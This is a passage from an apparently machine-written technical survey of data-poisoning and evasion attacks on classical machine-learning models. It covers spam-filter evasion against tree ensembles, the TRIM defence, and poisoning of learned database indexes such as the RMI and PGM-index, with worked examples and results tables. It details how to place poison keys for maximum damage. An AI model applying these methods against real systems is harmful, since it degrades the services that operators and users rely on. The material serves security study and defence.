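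Biggio and colleagues tested this poisoning attack on images of handwritten digits. In one run they copied a 7, labelled it as a 1 and let the procedure adjust its pixels, which gradually straightened the lower part of the 7. In the example runs, adding a single poison image to 100 training images raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. Mislabelling an image without adjusting its pixels did considerably less damage. However, with only 100 training images, each one has a lot of influence, and results varied widely between repeated runs. The attacker also knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues concede is generally unrealistic.

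*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) studies poisoning attacks on linear regression. The attacker chooses both the position of each poison point and the answer attached to it, whereas someone poisoning an index can't choose the answer. The attacks multiplied mean squared error by up to about 156. In one case study, the model recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can be dangerous at the wrong dose. The poisoning changed the dose for 75 percent of patients by an average of 93 percent.

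### The TRIM defence

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM. If the defender knew which points were honest, fitting the model would be easy, and with a good model the poison would stand out. TRIM starts with neither and improves both in turn:

1. Estimate how many of the training points are honest, and pick that many at random.
2. Fit the model to the chosen points.
3. Measure every point's residual, the distance between its actual value and the model's prediction, including points left out of the fit.
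4. Keep the points with the smallest residuals, in the same number as before, and refit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling.

For example, take five honest points on the line *y* = *x*, from (1, 1) to (5, 5), and one poison point at (5, 0). The defender expects one poison point, so TRIM keeps five of the six. Suppose the random choice leaves out (2, 2) and includes the poison. The fitted line is then *y* = 0.375*x* + 1.25, much flatter than *y* = *x*.

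| Point | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.625 | 0.625 |
| (2, 2) | 2.000 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 2.375 | 0.625 |
| (4, 4) | 2.750 | 1.250 |
| (5, 5) | 3.125 | 1.875 |
| (5, 0) | 3.125 | 3.125 |

The poison point has pulled the fitted line towards itself but still has the largest residual. TRIM discards it, restores (2, 2) and refits, which gives exactly *y* = *x*. Another round changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

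Refitting the model and reselecting the points can't increase the total error on the kept points, so TRIM always converges. The final set can still contain poison, particularly if many poison points lie along a separate line, but Jagielski and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error. In their tests, TRIM brought mean squared error to within 1 percent of the unpoisoned model's.

TRIM's weak point is the estimate in step 1 of how much poison the data contains. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with estimates from none to 10 percent and found that its success depended heavily on their accuracy. TRIM leaves some poison in the data if the estimate is too low, and removes legitimate points if it is too high. The legitimate points furthest from the line may carry information that is important for fitting the model. A defender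 rarely knows how many points an attacker has added, so the 1 percent figure is closer to a best case than to what a defender should expect.

### Why decision trees need a different attack

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a message has fewer than three links, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. Tree ensembles add up the numbers from many trees, often hundreds or thousands, and are among the most widely used models for data in tables. Some cardinality estimators use them too.

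The attack on support vector machines follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change does the most harm. A tree has no useful gradient. Changing an input slightly usually leaves every answer the same, so the output doesn't move at all, and then it jumps when the input crosses a threshold. Take two small trees that score email, with the filter blocking any message whose total is above zero:

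- Tree 1 gives −2 if the message has fewer than 3 links, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +2 if the message has 5 or more links. With fewer than 5, it gives −2 if there are fewer than 4 exclamation marks and +1 if there are 4 or more.

| | Fewer than 4 exclamation marks | 4 or more exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 links | −4 | −1 |
| 3 or 4 links | −1 | +2 |
| 5 or more links | +3 | +3 |

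Suppose a small ensemble of decision trees gives a spam message with 6 links and 4 exclamation marks a score of +3. Removing one link or one exclamation mark doesn't change the score, so the spammer can't use small edits to find out which changes would lower it. The score depends only on which thresholds the counts cross, so the spammer could check all six combinations in this example, but a real ensemble has far too many to list.

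Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph's *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) turned the search into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each question in the trees becomes a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the example, let *a* mean fewer than 3 links, *b* fewer than 5 links, and *c* fewer than 4 exclamation marks. A message with fewer than 3 links also has fewer than 5, so the program requires *a* ≤ *b*. Further constraints make each tree end at the one leaf that fits its answers, and require the values of those leaves to add up to a score that gets the message through the filter.

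The program then minimizes the number of removals. Getting below 5 links takes two removals, getting below 3 takes two more, and getting below 4 exclamation marks takes one, so the total is 2*a* + 2*b* + *c*. The minimum is 3, with *b* and *c* equal to 1, which means the spammer removes two links and one exclamation mark. To change as few features as possible instead, the spammer would remove four links and no exclamation marks.

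Software for integer programs can rule out large groups of combinations without checking each one. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an evading input is intractable in the worst case, but their solver could handle ordinary trained ensembles. They used it on models that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s, measuring distance in four ways, including the number of pixels changed and the largest change to any pixel. A boosted ensemble, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, misclassified only 0.25 percent of test images, against 1.5 percent for linear models. But boosted trees and random forests (ensembles of trees trained separately on random samples) were easier to fool on every measure than the other models tested, including the linear models and a small neural network.

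Their defence, adversarial boosting, trains the ensemble on attacks against itself. Before adding each tree, it changes up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to fool the current ensemble, then adds the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, the ensemble was slightly more accurate than before, and fooling it required changing more pixels than for any other model in the comparison. But it became easier to fool on the other three measures, because training against large changes to a few pixels had left it more vulnerable to small changes spread across many.

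Other robust training methods choose a tree's questions differently. Ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates the unchanged examples, while robust training assumes that an attacker can move each example by some fixed amount and judges the threshold by the worst result. Flagging mail with 3 or more links might separate the training mail perfectly, but if most of the spam has exactly 3, a spammer can get past that test by removing one. Robust training would choose a slightly less accurate question that leaves most spam far from the threshold. This protection also depends on guessing what the attacker can change, and by how much. The 2015 rankings come from one pair of digits and models of that period, so they are poor evidence about the tree ensembles in use today.

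### When the prediction stays inside the system

The two-level problem also describes attacks on learned database components, but there the attacker wants to maximise extra time, extra memory or leaked information. For the warfarin model, prediction error was itself the harm, since a wrong prediction meant a wrong dose. In a database, the poison that causes the largest prediction error may not do the most harm.

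A learned index can also check its prediction quickly, by comparing the key it finds with the one it wants. A spam filter has no such check, because a reliable test for spam would make the prediction unnecessary. Someone attacking an index has to slow down many lookups, since one badly predicted lookup takes only a fraction of a second, whereas a single successful evasion of a spam filter is enough to deliver a spam message.

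Removing poison is harder for a database than for an email provider. An email provider can leave a suspicious message out of the training set and still deliver it, which does little harm if the suspicion was wrong. A database can leave a suspicious key out of the model, but it still has to store the key and find it on request. Removing a key also changes the rank of every larger one, so TRIM works poorly for indexes.

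## Poisoning the linear models inside an index

The two-level problem usually takes a lot of computation to solve because the attacker has to work out how each choice of poison will change the victim's model. If the model is a least-squares line fitted to keys and ranks, a short formula gives the error of the best line directly. Kornaropoulos and colleagues built their attack on this formula, first for a single line and then for a whole RMI.

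The attacker knows all the legitimate keys but can only choose where to add new ones. Each added key raises the rank of every larger key, so a single insertion can make the line fit badly even for keys far from the new one.

### The error of the best line

For any set of keys, the mean squared error of the least-squares line is

Var(rank) − Cov(key, rank)² / Var(key).

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Cov is the covariance, which averages the product of each key's distance from the mean key and its rank's distance from the mean rank. (The first theorem in the paper by Kornaropoulos and colleagues prints the two variances the wrong way round, which would give the error of predicting keys from ranks. The formula in their attack has them in the right places.)

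The ranks of *n* keys are always 1 to *n*, so Var(rank) is (*n*² − 1)/12 whatever the keys are. The attacker can therefore do harm only by shrinking the second term, which means making the relation between key and rank less linear.

For the keys 2, 6, 7 and 12, Var(rank) is 1.25, Var(key) is 12.69 and the covariance is 3.875, so the error is 1.25 − 3.875²/12.69, or about 0.067. An attacker with one poison key can place it in any of the seven free positions between 2 and 12.

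| Key added | Its rank | Mean squared error of the new line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.137 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.180 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.138 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.054 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.083 |

The best choice is 5, which multiplies the error by 2.7. It creates a run of consecutive keys, 5, 6 and 7, where the ranks rise much faster than elsewhere, and no straight line can match that rise and still pass close to the points for 2 and 12. The new line predicts position 3.25 for key 7, whose rank is now 4. The four legitimate keys account for their full share of the error, with a mean squared error of 0.181. Adding 10 would improve the fit, because it fills the widest gap with a point close to the line.

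The attack does only slight damage to lookups. If the index rounds its predictions down, a search for 6 now has to move one place, as a search for 7 already did.

Adding a key far outside the existing range, such as 1,000, would do more harm, raising the error to 0.98. But such a key is an obvious outlier, so Kornaropoulos and colleagues allow only poison keys between the smallest and largest legitimate keys.

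### Why the attacker checks only the ends of gaps

In the table, the error falls and then rises from 8 to 11 and from 3 to 5. In both gaps, the worst position for the index is at one end, right beside a legitimate key, and this pattern makes the attack fast.

Moving a poison key within a gap doesn't change any key's rank, so the other points on the graph stay where they are. If the poison key is between 7 and 12, it has rank 4 and key 12 moves up to rank 5. A line fitted to only the four legitimate points would reach rank 4 at about key 9.8. A poison key there would lie on that line and add nothing to the total error. The further the attacker moves it from 9.8 in either direction within the gap, the worse the fit becomes.

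Kornaropoulos and colleagues saw this shape in every experiment and conjectured that the error is convex within each gap, meaning that its graph curves upwards throughout. They argued for this informally but did not prove it. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), who attacked the PGM-index, prove something slightly weaker in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*. They show that as a poison key moves across a gap, the error rises all the way, falls all the way, or falls and then rises, so it is always greatest at one end of the gap. Their proof uses the fact that the remaining keys and their ranks increase together, which makes their covariance positive. Checking the ends of the gaps therefore always finds the most damaging single key, even though the convexity conjecture is still open.

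This saves a lot of work, because a million keys spread over a billion possible values leave about 999 million free positions but fewer than two million gap endpoints.

The attacker also doesn't have to recalculate the whole error at each candidate position. The formula needs only three sums that depend on where the poison goes: the keys, the squares of the keys, and each key multiplied by its rank. With poison at 3, these are 30, 242 and 114. Moving it to 5 adds 2 to the first sum, 16 to the second and 4 to the third, because the poison moves two units and its rank stays at 2. Moving it on to 8 takes it past 6 and 7, which each drop back one rank, so the third sum loses 13 for those two keys and gains 22 for the poison. Each step takes the same small amount of arithmetic however many keys the index holds, so the attacker can find the best poison in one pass over the sorted keys.

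### Adding more than one key

To place several keys, the attack inserts the best single key, treats it as part of the data, and repeats this search until the budget runs out. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best immediate step each time without looking ahead.

In the example, the second key would be 4, which raises the error from 0.180 to 0.330. The index now contains every key from 4 to 7. On larger datasets the attack also adds poison keys where keys are already dense, which exaggerates any bends in the curve. The poison keys are hard to filter out because they sit among legitimate ones.

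Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested the greedy attack on evenly distributed random keys, with up to 15 percent poison and 20 sets of keys for each configuration. The hundredfold increase in mean squared error mentioned earlier was the largest. To correct the average prediction, a lookup had to move across about 5 percent of the dataset.

The attack worked best when the keys were sparse, because there were more free positions for poison. When legitimate keys already filled 80 percent of the range, the increase in error was much smaller. The attack also worked best on data that a line fits well. On keys drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, which a line fits badly, the largest increase was only eightfold. These ratios depend heavily on the model's original error, so a hundredfold increase may mean that a nearly perfect model has become a mediocre one.

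Evenly distributed keys are still a reasonable test. An RMI divides its data among many small models so that the keys each one gets are close to evenly distributed, which favours the attacker.

### Dividing the poison among the models of an RMI

An attacker targeting an RMI must also decide how many poison keys to put in each lower model. Spreading them evenly is simple but wasteful, because some models are much easier to damage than others. Putting them all in a few models might make the attack easier to detect.

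Kornaropoulos and colleagues split the problem into two parts. The greedy attack on a single line chooses the keys within each model, and a second procedure chooses how many keys each model gets:

1. Give every model an equal share of the poison and place it with the greedy attack.
2. For each pair of neighbouring models, calculate what would happen to the average error if one poison key moved from the first to the second and one legitimate key moved the other way. Do the same in the opposite direction.
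3. Make whichever exchange raises the average error most, unless it would push a model over its limit.
4. Update the affected calculations and repeat until the gain becomes negligible.

The attacker exchanges a legitimate key to keep the number of keys in each model constant, because the attack assumes that the RMI divides its data into equal parts. Each model can receive at most two or three times its equal share of the poison keys. For instance, with 1,000 keys per model and 10 percent poison, the equal share is 100 keys and the limit is 200 or 300. The choice between the two limits made little difference in the experiments. Each exchange involves only two models, so the attacker has to recalculate only six of the stored effects.

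Small models also make the greedy step practical. Its running time grows with the number of keys multiplied by the number of poison keys. With 100,000 poison keys, poisoning one line over a million keys takes on the order of 100 billion steps. Poisoning 1,000 models of 1,000 keys each takes about a thousandth as many steps for the first placement.

The attack does not target the top model, which is a neural network in the original design. It assumes that this model will always direct a stored key to the right lower model, even after the poison has shifted the ranks. This assumption makes the analysis manageable, but in a real RMI the top model's prediction determines which lower model handles each key. The lower models can therefore have very unequal numbers of keys, and poison may change which of them handles a key.

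The results, again measured as increases in mean squared error, were much larger on synthetic data than on real data.

| Data | Whole RMI | Worst single model |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly distributed keys | Up to 150 times | Up to 1,000 times |
| Log-normal keys (crowded at the low end, sparse at the high end) | Up to 300 times | Up to 3,000 times |
| Salaries of Miami-Dade County employees | 4 to 24 times | Up to 70 times |

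One version of the abstract gives 3,000 times for the whole RMI as well, but this is a misprint for 300. On a second real dataset, the latitudes of about 303,000 schools in OpenStreetMap, the error of the whole RMI also rose by 4 to 24 times.

The real datasets were small. The salary dataset had only 5,300 distinct values, divided among 26 to 106 models, while one of the synthetic tests used 100,000 models with 100 keys each. Kornaropoulos and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to this difference in size. Another reason may be that real data is irregular, so the lines fitted it less well before the attack. On the salaries, 10 percent poison tripled the average distance between the predicted and true positions, which is a more useful figure than any in the table because it isn't squared.

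In all the datasets, models with more keys suffered larger increases. Using fewer models, each with more keys, therefore saves memory but makes the index more vulnerable to poisoning.

### How close the greedy attack comes to the worst case

An attack shows that some damage is possible, but a defender also needs to know whether a better attack could do much more. Kornaropoulos and colleagues had no proof that the greedy method was optimal with several keys, though it matched an exhaustive search on every dataset they tried.

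Sato and colleagues found that the greedy attack isn't always optimal. Their counterexample has seven keys: 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The best single poison key is 12, narrowly ahead of 37, so the greedy attack takes 12 and then adds 10, giving a mean squared error of 0.56. The best pair is 37 and 38, which fill the gap between 36 and 39 and give an error of 0.60.

They also proved that every poison key in an optimal attack is adjacent to a legitimate key, either directly or through an unbroken run of other poison keys. If a block of poison keys had free space on both sides, sliding it in at least one direction would increase the error. This theorem makes it possible to find the true optimum for small cases. With 50 legitimate keys and five poison keys in a range of 1,000 values, it reduces the number of arrangements to check from about six trillion to at most about 88 million. In 3,000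 small cases with one to five poison keys, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93 percent of the optimal error.

For larger cases, Sato and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the error that any attack with the same number of keys can cause. To do this, they make the attacker's task easier in two ways. The attacker may use any key repeatedly, including one already in the index, and may choose the poison after the slope of the line has been fixed, whereas in a real attack the poison changes the slope. For any fixed slope, the worst arrangement puts all the poison on one key or divides it between the smallest and largest keys. That leaves few arrangements to compare, and the two faster versions of the calculation never took more than 0.003 seconds in the tests.

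With 1,000 legitimate keys, the bound was on average 1.03 times the error that the greedy attack achieved, and at most 1.25 times. The gap was smallest on irregular data and larger on evenly distributed keys. It also grew somewhat with the number of keys, and in one outlying case the greedy attack reached only 64 percent of the bound. Some of the gap may exist because the bound is too high, since both of the extra freedoms it allows are unrealistic.

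The optimal attacks also had a simple form, with at most three blocks of poison: one beside the smallest key, one beside the largest and one somewhere between. An attack restricted to this form matched the optimum in all 3,000 small cases, although Sato and colleagues constructed a few exceptions. With 1,000 keys, it was never worse than the greedy attack and sometimes raised the error about 16 percent further. A faster, approximate version did almost as well but still took about 20 times as long as the greedy method.

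So the greedy attack is a fair guide to how much squared error a well-informed attacker can cause in a single line. If an operator can tolerate a tenfold increase in error, a defender could also use the bound to calculate a number of insertions that is certain not to raise the error by more than that. That number is likely to be small, because 4 percent poison was enough to cause a tenfold increase in some of the experiments. Sato and colleagues say that their analysis does not apply directly to a whole RMI, though it can be used on each of the lines inside it.

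### How much slower lookups become

Kornaropoulos and colleagues conclude that their attacks "achieve significant slow-down in every tested scenario", but they measured prediction error, not delay. The delay that a given error causes depends first on how the index corrects it.

If the index uses binary search, the stored error window has to cover the model's worst error, so one badly predicted key slows lookups for every key in that model. With exponential search, a key's prediction error slows only lookups for that key.

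Averaging squared errors can also exaggerate the harm. Suppose an RMI has four models that each handle a quarter of the lookups, with every prediction wrong by 10 positions, and an attacker makes one model's predictions wrong by 200. The mean squared error rises from 100 to about 10,000. Three quarters of lookups are unaffected, and the rest need eight or nine more comparisons with exponential search, so the average lookup needs about two more.

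The size of the model also limits the damage. The mean squared error can't exceed Var(rank), so a line fitted to 1,000 keys, poison included, has a root-mean-square error of at most 289 positions. Exponential search corrects an error of that size in fewer than 20 comparisons. An advantage of using many small models is that an attacker who ruins any one of them still can't move its predictions very far from the correct positions.

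Direct measurements of lookup time show modest slowdowns. In *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures*, Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein (2022) ran the greedy attack on 1,000 synthetic keys, with 1 to 20 percent poison, but did not test an RMI. Ordinary least-squares regression slowed down sharply as the poison increased. The PGM-index took up to 1.3 times as long per lookup, although the abstract gives the worst deterioration as 20 percent. ALEX showed no significant effect, probably because the gaps in its arrays absorb awkward keys. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) found that poisoning ALEX's data in advance did substantially less harm, and less lasting harm, than attacking the index while it was running.

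They did test several other ways of fitting a line, and three of these kept lookup times fairly stable even with a lot of poison. One of the three, LogTE, belongs to a family of methods that minimise the logarithm of the error instead of its square. The logarithm is closer to how long a search takes, and it gives a few very large errors much less influence over the line. Averaged over all levels of poisoning, the different regression methods had similar lookup times, between 30 and 40 nanoseconds. Kornaropoulos and colleagues had argued that replacing least squares with a more robust model would remove much of a learned index's advantage in speed or memory. These results suggest that a line fitted differently might avoid that loss, though a test on 1,000 keys is far too small to settle it.

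Sato and colleagues timed a single least-squares line with exponential search, also on 1,000 keys. At 20 percent poison, lookups took up to 1.6 times as long. Adding the same number of random keys had almost no effect, so the slowdown came from the choice of keys, not the extra data. But 1,000 eight-byte keys fit in a processor's fastest cache, where lookups are so quick that a few extra comparisons add a large fraction to their time. The same comparisons matter less in a table of several hundred million keys, where most lookups have to wait for main memory.

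The best evidence on a full-sized RMI comes from Sato and colleagues' later work on the PGM-index. They also timed other indexes holding 200 million to 800 million legitimate keys, with 10 percent poison. The attack Kornaropoulos and colleagues designed for RMIs slowed the RMI by at most 4 percent. Poison designed for the PGM-index slowed the RMI by up to 40 percent. That poison targets the largest error in each stretch of keys instead of the average squared error.

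Sato and colleagues suggest several reasons why the specialised attack did so badly. Squared error is a poor proxy for search time, since a few enormous errors can dominate it. The attack also assumes that the lower models are of equal size. Finally, it starts by dividing the poison evenly and improves the division one exchange at a time, which may leave it far from the best one. Sato and colleagues were comparing their own attack with a competitor's. The RMI also had the same small size of 0.19 megabytes on every real dataset, so a different configuration might narrow the gap. Even so, an increase of a few percent is very weak for an attack known for raising error by hundreds of times.

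Their timings on real datasets also show whether a poisoned RMI is still worth using, by comparing it with a B+-tree that holds the same poisoned data (last column).

| Dataset | Poisoned RMI, microseconds per lookup | Compared with the clean RMI | B+-tree, microseconds per lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0.98 | 1.18 times | 0.95 |
| OpenStreetMap cells | 1.51 | 1.02 times | 0.93 |
| Facebook user IDs | 1.35 | 1.00 times | 0.80 |
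| YCSB (a database benchmark) | 0.72 | 1.33 times | 0.80 |
| Map longitudes | 0.85 | 1.09 times | 0.80 |
| Combined longitudes and latitudes | 1.27 | 1.03 times | 0.81 |

Differences of a few percent may be noise. On the Facebook data, for example, adding random keys appeared to make the RMI 11 percent faster.

The largest slowdown was on the YCSB keys, which are very regular, but the RMI had been so much faster than the B+-tree there that it remained faster after poisoning. On the Amazon data, the clean RMI took about 0.83 microseconds and the clean B+-tree about 0.96, so a smaller slowdown was enough to cancel the advantage. On three of the other datasets, the RMI was already much slower than the B+-tree before the attack, and poisoning changed little. The RMI still used far less memory than the B+-tree, which took between 15.6 and 62.3 megabytes. Poisoning can't make an RMI larger because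 its number of models is fixed in advance.

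## Poisoning an index that has worst-case guarantees

Unlike an RMI, a PGM-index can grow when an attacker poisons it. It keeps every predicted position within ε positions of the correct one and uses as many line segments as the data requires, so an attacker has to make the data require more segments. Sato and colleagues designed PGM-Attack to do this.

### How the index builds its segments, and what they cost

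The construction can be pictured by drawing each key as a vertical bar from ε below its rank to ε above it. A line can serve as a segment if it crosses the bar of every key it covers. Many lines cross the first two bars, and each further bar rules some of them out. When none of the remaining lines crosses the next bar, the algorithm keeps one of them as the segment and starts a new segment from the next key. Ferragina and Vinciguerra adopted this method from earlier work on compressing time series. In one of their tests, it processed 715 million timestamps in 2.6 seconds.

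If the bottom level has *m* segments, the index takes O(*m*) space and a lookup takes O(log *m* + log ε) time. The log *m* term is the time to find the right segment, and the log ε term is the time for the binary search around the predicted position. The upper levels add little memory because, with ε = 128, each level has at most 1/256 as many segments as the one below.

The operator fixes ε, so the attacker's target is *m*, and raising it costs the index far more memory than time.

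With ε = 128, each segment is guaranteed to cover at least 2ε = 256 keys, but segments cover far more on ordinary data. *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?* (2024) explains that the expected number of keys per segment grows with ε², provided ε is large compared with how unevenly the keys are spaced. *Piecewise Linear Approximation in Learned Index Structures* (2025) derives similar growth for independent draws from a wide range of distributions, and *The Anatomy of Piecewise-Linear Learned Indexes* (2026) reports constants that predict the measured coverage to within 0.3 percent. In one of Sato and colleagues' datasets, 200 million uniformly random keys, the average segment covered about 58,000 keys. But these analyses treat the keys, or the gaps between them, as random, and an attacker's keys need not be.

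### Making one line fit badly

PGM-Attack builds on the simpler problem of adding a few keys so that the best line through all the points has the largest possible error. Error here means the error of the worst-predicted key, because ε limits the error of each key separately. Unlike the mean squared error, this maximum error has no known short formula.

Sato and colleagues use the keys 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39 as an example.

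| Poison keys | Largest error of the best line |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| 33 or 34 alone | 0.86 |
| 16, 18, 19 or 20 alone | 0.90 |
| 18 and 19 | 1.25 |
| 33 and 34 | 1.26 |

Adding keys 33 and 34 raises key 39 from rank 7 to rank 9 and leaves key 32 at rank 5. A line from the first point to the last then passes 2.53 positions above the point for key 32. Lowering the line by half that distance makes it 1.26 too high at key 32 and 1.26 too low at both ends, and no other line has a smaller maximum error.

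A greedy attack misses the best pair because it starts with one of the best single keys (16, 18, 19 or 20), and the best pair contains none of them. It reaches 1.25 at best. The shortfall is tiny in this example but can be larger with more keys.

Sato and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal set in which every poison key touches a legitimate key, either directly or through an unbroken run of other poison keys. As with least-squares lines, if a block of poison keys has free space on both sides, the attacker can slide it in at least one direction until it touches a neighbour, without reducing the error. An optimal set need not have this form. Key 19, for instance, does as much harm as 18 or 20 but touches no legitimate key. For two poison keys in the example, the theorem reduces the search from 496 pairs to at most 78.

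If the index accepts repeated keys, an optimal attack can put all its poison on a single existing key. This led Sato and colleagues to try placing the poison in a single run of consecutive integers when repeats are not allowed. The least-squares attacks they studied earlier often needed up to three separate blocks. They tested single runs on stretches of 100 keys from nine datasets, with 2 to 20 poison keys. A single run was certainly optimal in 8,994 of 9,000 cases. It never did worse than the greedy attack, which fell short in 3,105 cases, by up to 4.4 positions.

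Each poison key raised the largest error by about 0.4 positions. The increase can't exceed 0.5, because a poison key moves later keys up by one rank, and raising the whole line by half a position splits that shift between the keys before the poison and those after it.

### Cutting a segment short

A PGM-index ends each segment before the error of its line would exceed ε, so the attacker wants each segment to cover as few legitimate keys as possible.

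This can change which poison is best. With ε = 1, the seven keys in the example fit on one segment, even after any single insertion. Adding 33 and 34 forces a break, but the first segment still covers five legitimate keys. Adding 18 and 19 reduces that to three. The best choice is 14 and 16, which reduces it to two (keys 1 and 15), although the largest error over the whole set is then only 1.13.

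The two problems are still closely related. If the best possible attack leaves *C* legitimate keys on the segment, the attacker can find an optimal one by maximising the error over the first *C* + 1 legitimate keys. In the example, *C* is 2, and 14 and 16 are the pair that maximises the error over keys 1, 15 and 17.

A segment in a real index may cover tens of thousands of keys, and refitting the line for every possible run of poison would take too long. Sato and colleagues therefore consider only about 40 heights at which the line can start. For each height, they calculate in advance which slopes would fit the keys before and after the poison, so they can test a run just by checking whether those ranges overlap. This was more than 1,000 times faster than refitting in the largest cases, and the poison it found did almost as much damage.

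In tests with ε = 64, the number of legitimate keys per segment fell almost linearly as poison keys were added, to little more than one at about 2ε poison keys. A run of 2ε + 1 consecutive integers right after a segment's first key raises the rank by more than 2ε over almost no distance. Any line that stays within ε of both ends of this jump is too steep to fit the next legitimate key, unless that key is very close.

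### Spreading the poison over the whole index

The full attack works from left to right. For each segment, it tries ten lengths of run, from no poison up to 2ε + 1 keys, and gives each option a score:

legitimate keys left on the segment + θ × poison keys used.

The attack chooses the option with the lowest score. θ estimates how many legitimate keys one poison key could remove from a later segment. Suppose a segment covers 1,000 legitimate keys and 257 poison keys would cut that to one. If θ is 3, using the poison scores 1 + 3 × 257 = 772 and leaving the segment alone scores 1,000, so the attack uses the poison. If θ is 5, using the poison scores 1 + 5 × 257 = 1,286, so the attack saves it for later. The attack raises θ when it is using up its poison keys too fast and lowers it when it is using them too slowly.

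This method is a heuristic, because poison in one segment moves the start of every later segment and the method doesn't revise earlier choices. With ε = 128 and 10 percent poison, the attack took between 1 and 15 hours per dataset on one machine, though an attacker could do that work in advance.

Sato and colleagues tested it on six real datasets of 200 million or 800 million keys and three synthetic ones of 200 million. The table shows the results for the real datasets, with ε = 128 and 10 percent poison. The ceiling is a proven limit on what any attack with the same number of keys could achieve.

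| Dataset | Segments before | Segments after | Growth | Ceiling on growth | Poison keys per added segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 268,000 | 670,000 | 2.5 times | 4.6 times | 200 |
| OpenStreetMap cells | 668,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.5 times | 2.9 times | 240 |
| Facebook user IDs | 256,000 | 374,000 | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 170 |
| YCSB | 663 | 79,800 | 120 times | 196 times | 250 |
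| Map longitudes | 13,700 | 92,400 | 6.7 times | 11.2 times | 250 |
| Combined longitudes and latitudes | 58,100 | 138,000 | 2.4 times | 4.2 times | 250 |

The growth in segments varies enormously, but each extra segment takes roughly 2ε poison keys, or somewhat fewer on irregular data. The approximation that Sato and colleagues give for the growth simplifies to the same rule. The 120-fold increase therefore mainly reflects how few segments the YCSB index had before the attack. Its keys are almost evenly spread, so each segment covered about 300,000 of them.

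Two simpler attacks without this planning were much less effective. Inserting the same number of random keys multiplied the number of segments by at most 1.3, except on YCSB, where it doubled. Inserting keys at random positions next to legitimate keys did little better, with a maximum factor of 2.4 on YCSB. With 1 percent poison, PGM-Attack multiplied the number of segments by 15.5 on YCSB, but only by 1.1 to 1.6 on the other real datasets.

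A larger ε often makes the index more sensitive to poisoning. On uniformly random keys, the attack multiplied the number of segments by 4.6 with ε = 16 and by 24.5 with ε = 128. On such data, doubling ε cuts the original number of segments to about a quarter, as the ε² theory predicts, but only halves the number that a fixed amount of poison can add. On the Facebook IDs, doubling ε halves both numbers, and the number of segments grew by a factor of about 1.5 at every ε tested. This sensitivity is not a good reason to choose a small ε, though, because on the random keys the poisoned index with ε = 128 had 83,700 segments, fewer than half as many as the clean index with ε = 16.

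### How much worse could an attack be?

One poison key can raise the minimum number of segments by at most one. If the key falls inside a segment, splitting the segment there and shifting everything after it up by one position accommodates the key. Sato and colleagues also construct data on which every poison key adds a segment, so no lower limit holds for all data. The limit is useless for planning, though, because it allows 80 million extra segments on the Amazon data.

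To get a tighter ceiling for a particular dataset, they divide the keys into blocks and fix the slope of the lines within each block, which makes the index less efficient. They also let the attacker repeat keys. Each poison key can raise the largest error by at most half a position, so they can calculate the fewest poison keys needed to end a segment at any given point, and then the most breaks the attacker could cause within the budget. Both changes favour the attacker, so the result is a valid ceiling for the real index.

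In every test, the upper bound was at most 1.92 times what PGM-Attack achieved. The attack therefore reached at least 52 percent of the true maximum, and possibly much more, because the true maximum may be lower than the bound.

Sato and colleagues point out that this ceiling is less than a tenth of the general limit of one segment per poison key. It improves less on the original guarantee of at least 2ε keys per segment. For the poisoned Facebook data, that guarantee allows about 859,000 segments and the new ceiling allows 668,000. For YCSB, the new ceiling is 130,000, between six and seven times lower than the guarantee allows. Calculating the ceiling would therefore be most informative for an operator with regular data.

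### Losing the advantage without breaking the guarantee

Ferragina and Vinciguerra prove that a PGM-index's query time and space grow no faster than a B-tree's as the table grows. This limit has to hold for the worst possible data, so it is very loose for regular data. With ε = 128, it allows about 781,000 segments for 200 million keys, while the clean YCSB index had 663. The attack could multiply the clean index's segment count by 120 and still leave it at about a tenth of the limit.

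The next table shows how much of the index's practical advantage remained.

| Dataset | Times smaller than a B+-tree, clean | Times smaller, poisoned | Microseconds per lookup, clean | Microseconds per lookup, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 14 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| OpenStreetMap cells | 5 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Facebook user IDs | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| YCSB | 1,300 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
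| Map longitudes | 65 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Combined longitudes and latitudes | 16 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Lookups slowed by at most 22 percent, compared with 3 percent when the added keys were random. Sato and colleagues think lookups probably slowed because the index's bottom level grew and fit less well in the processor's cache. On the Amazon and YCSB data, the clean PGM-index was clearly faster than a B+-tree, but after poisoning the two were about equally fast. On the OpenStreetMap cells and the longitudes, the poisoned PGM-index was slower than the B+-tree.

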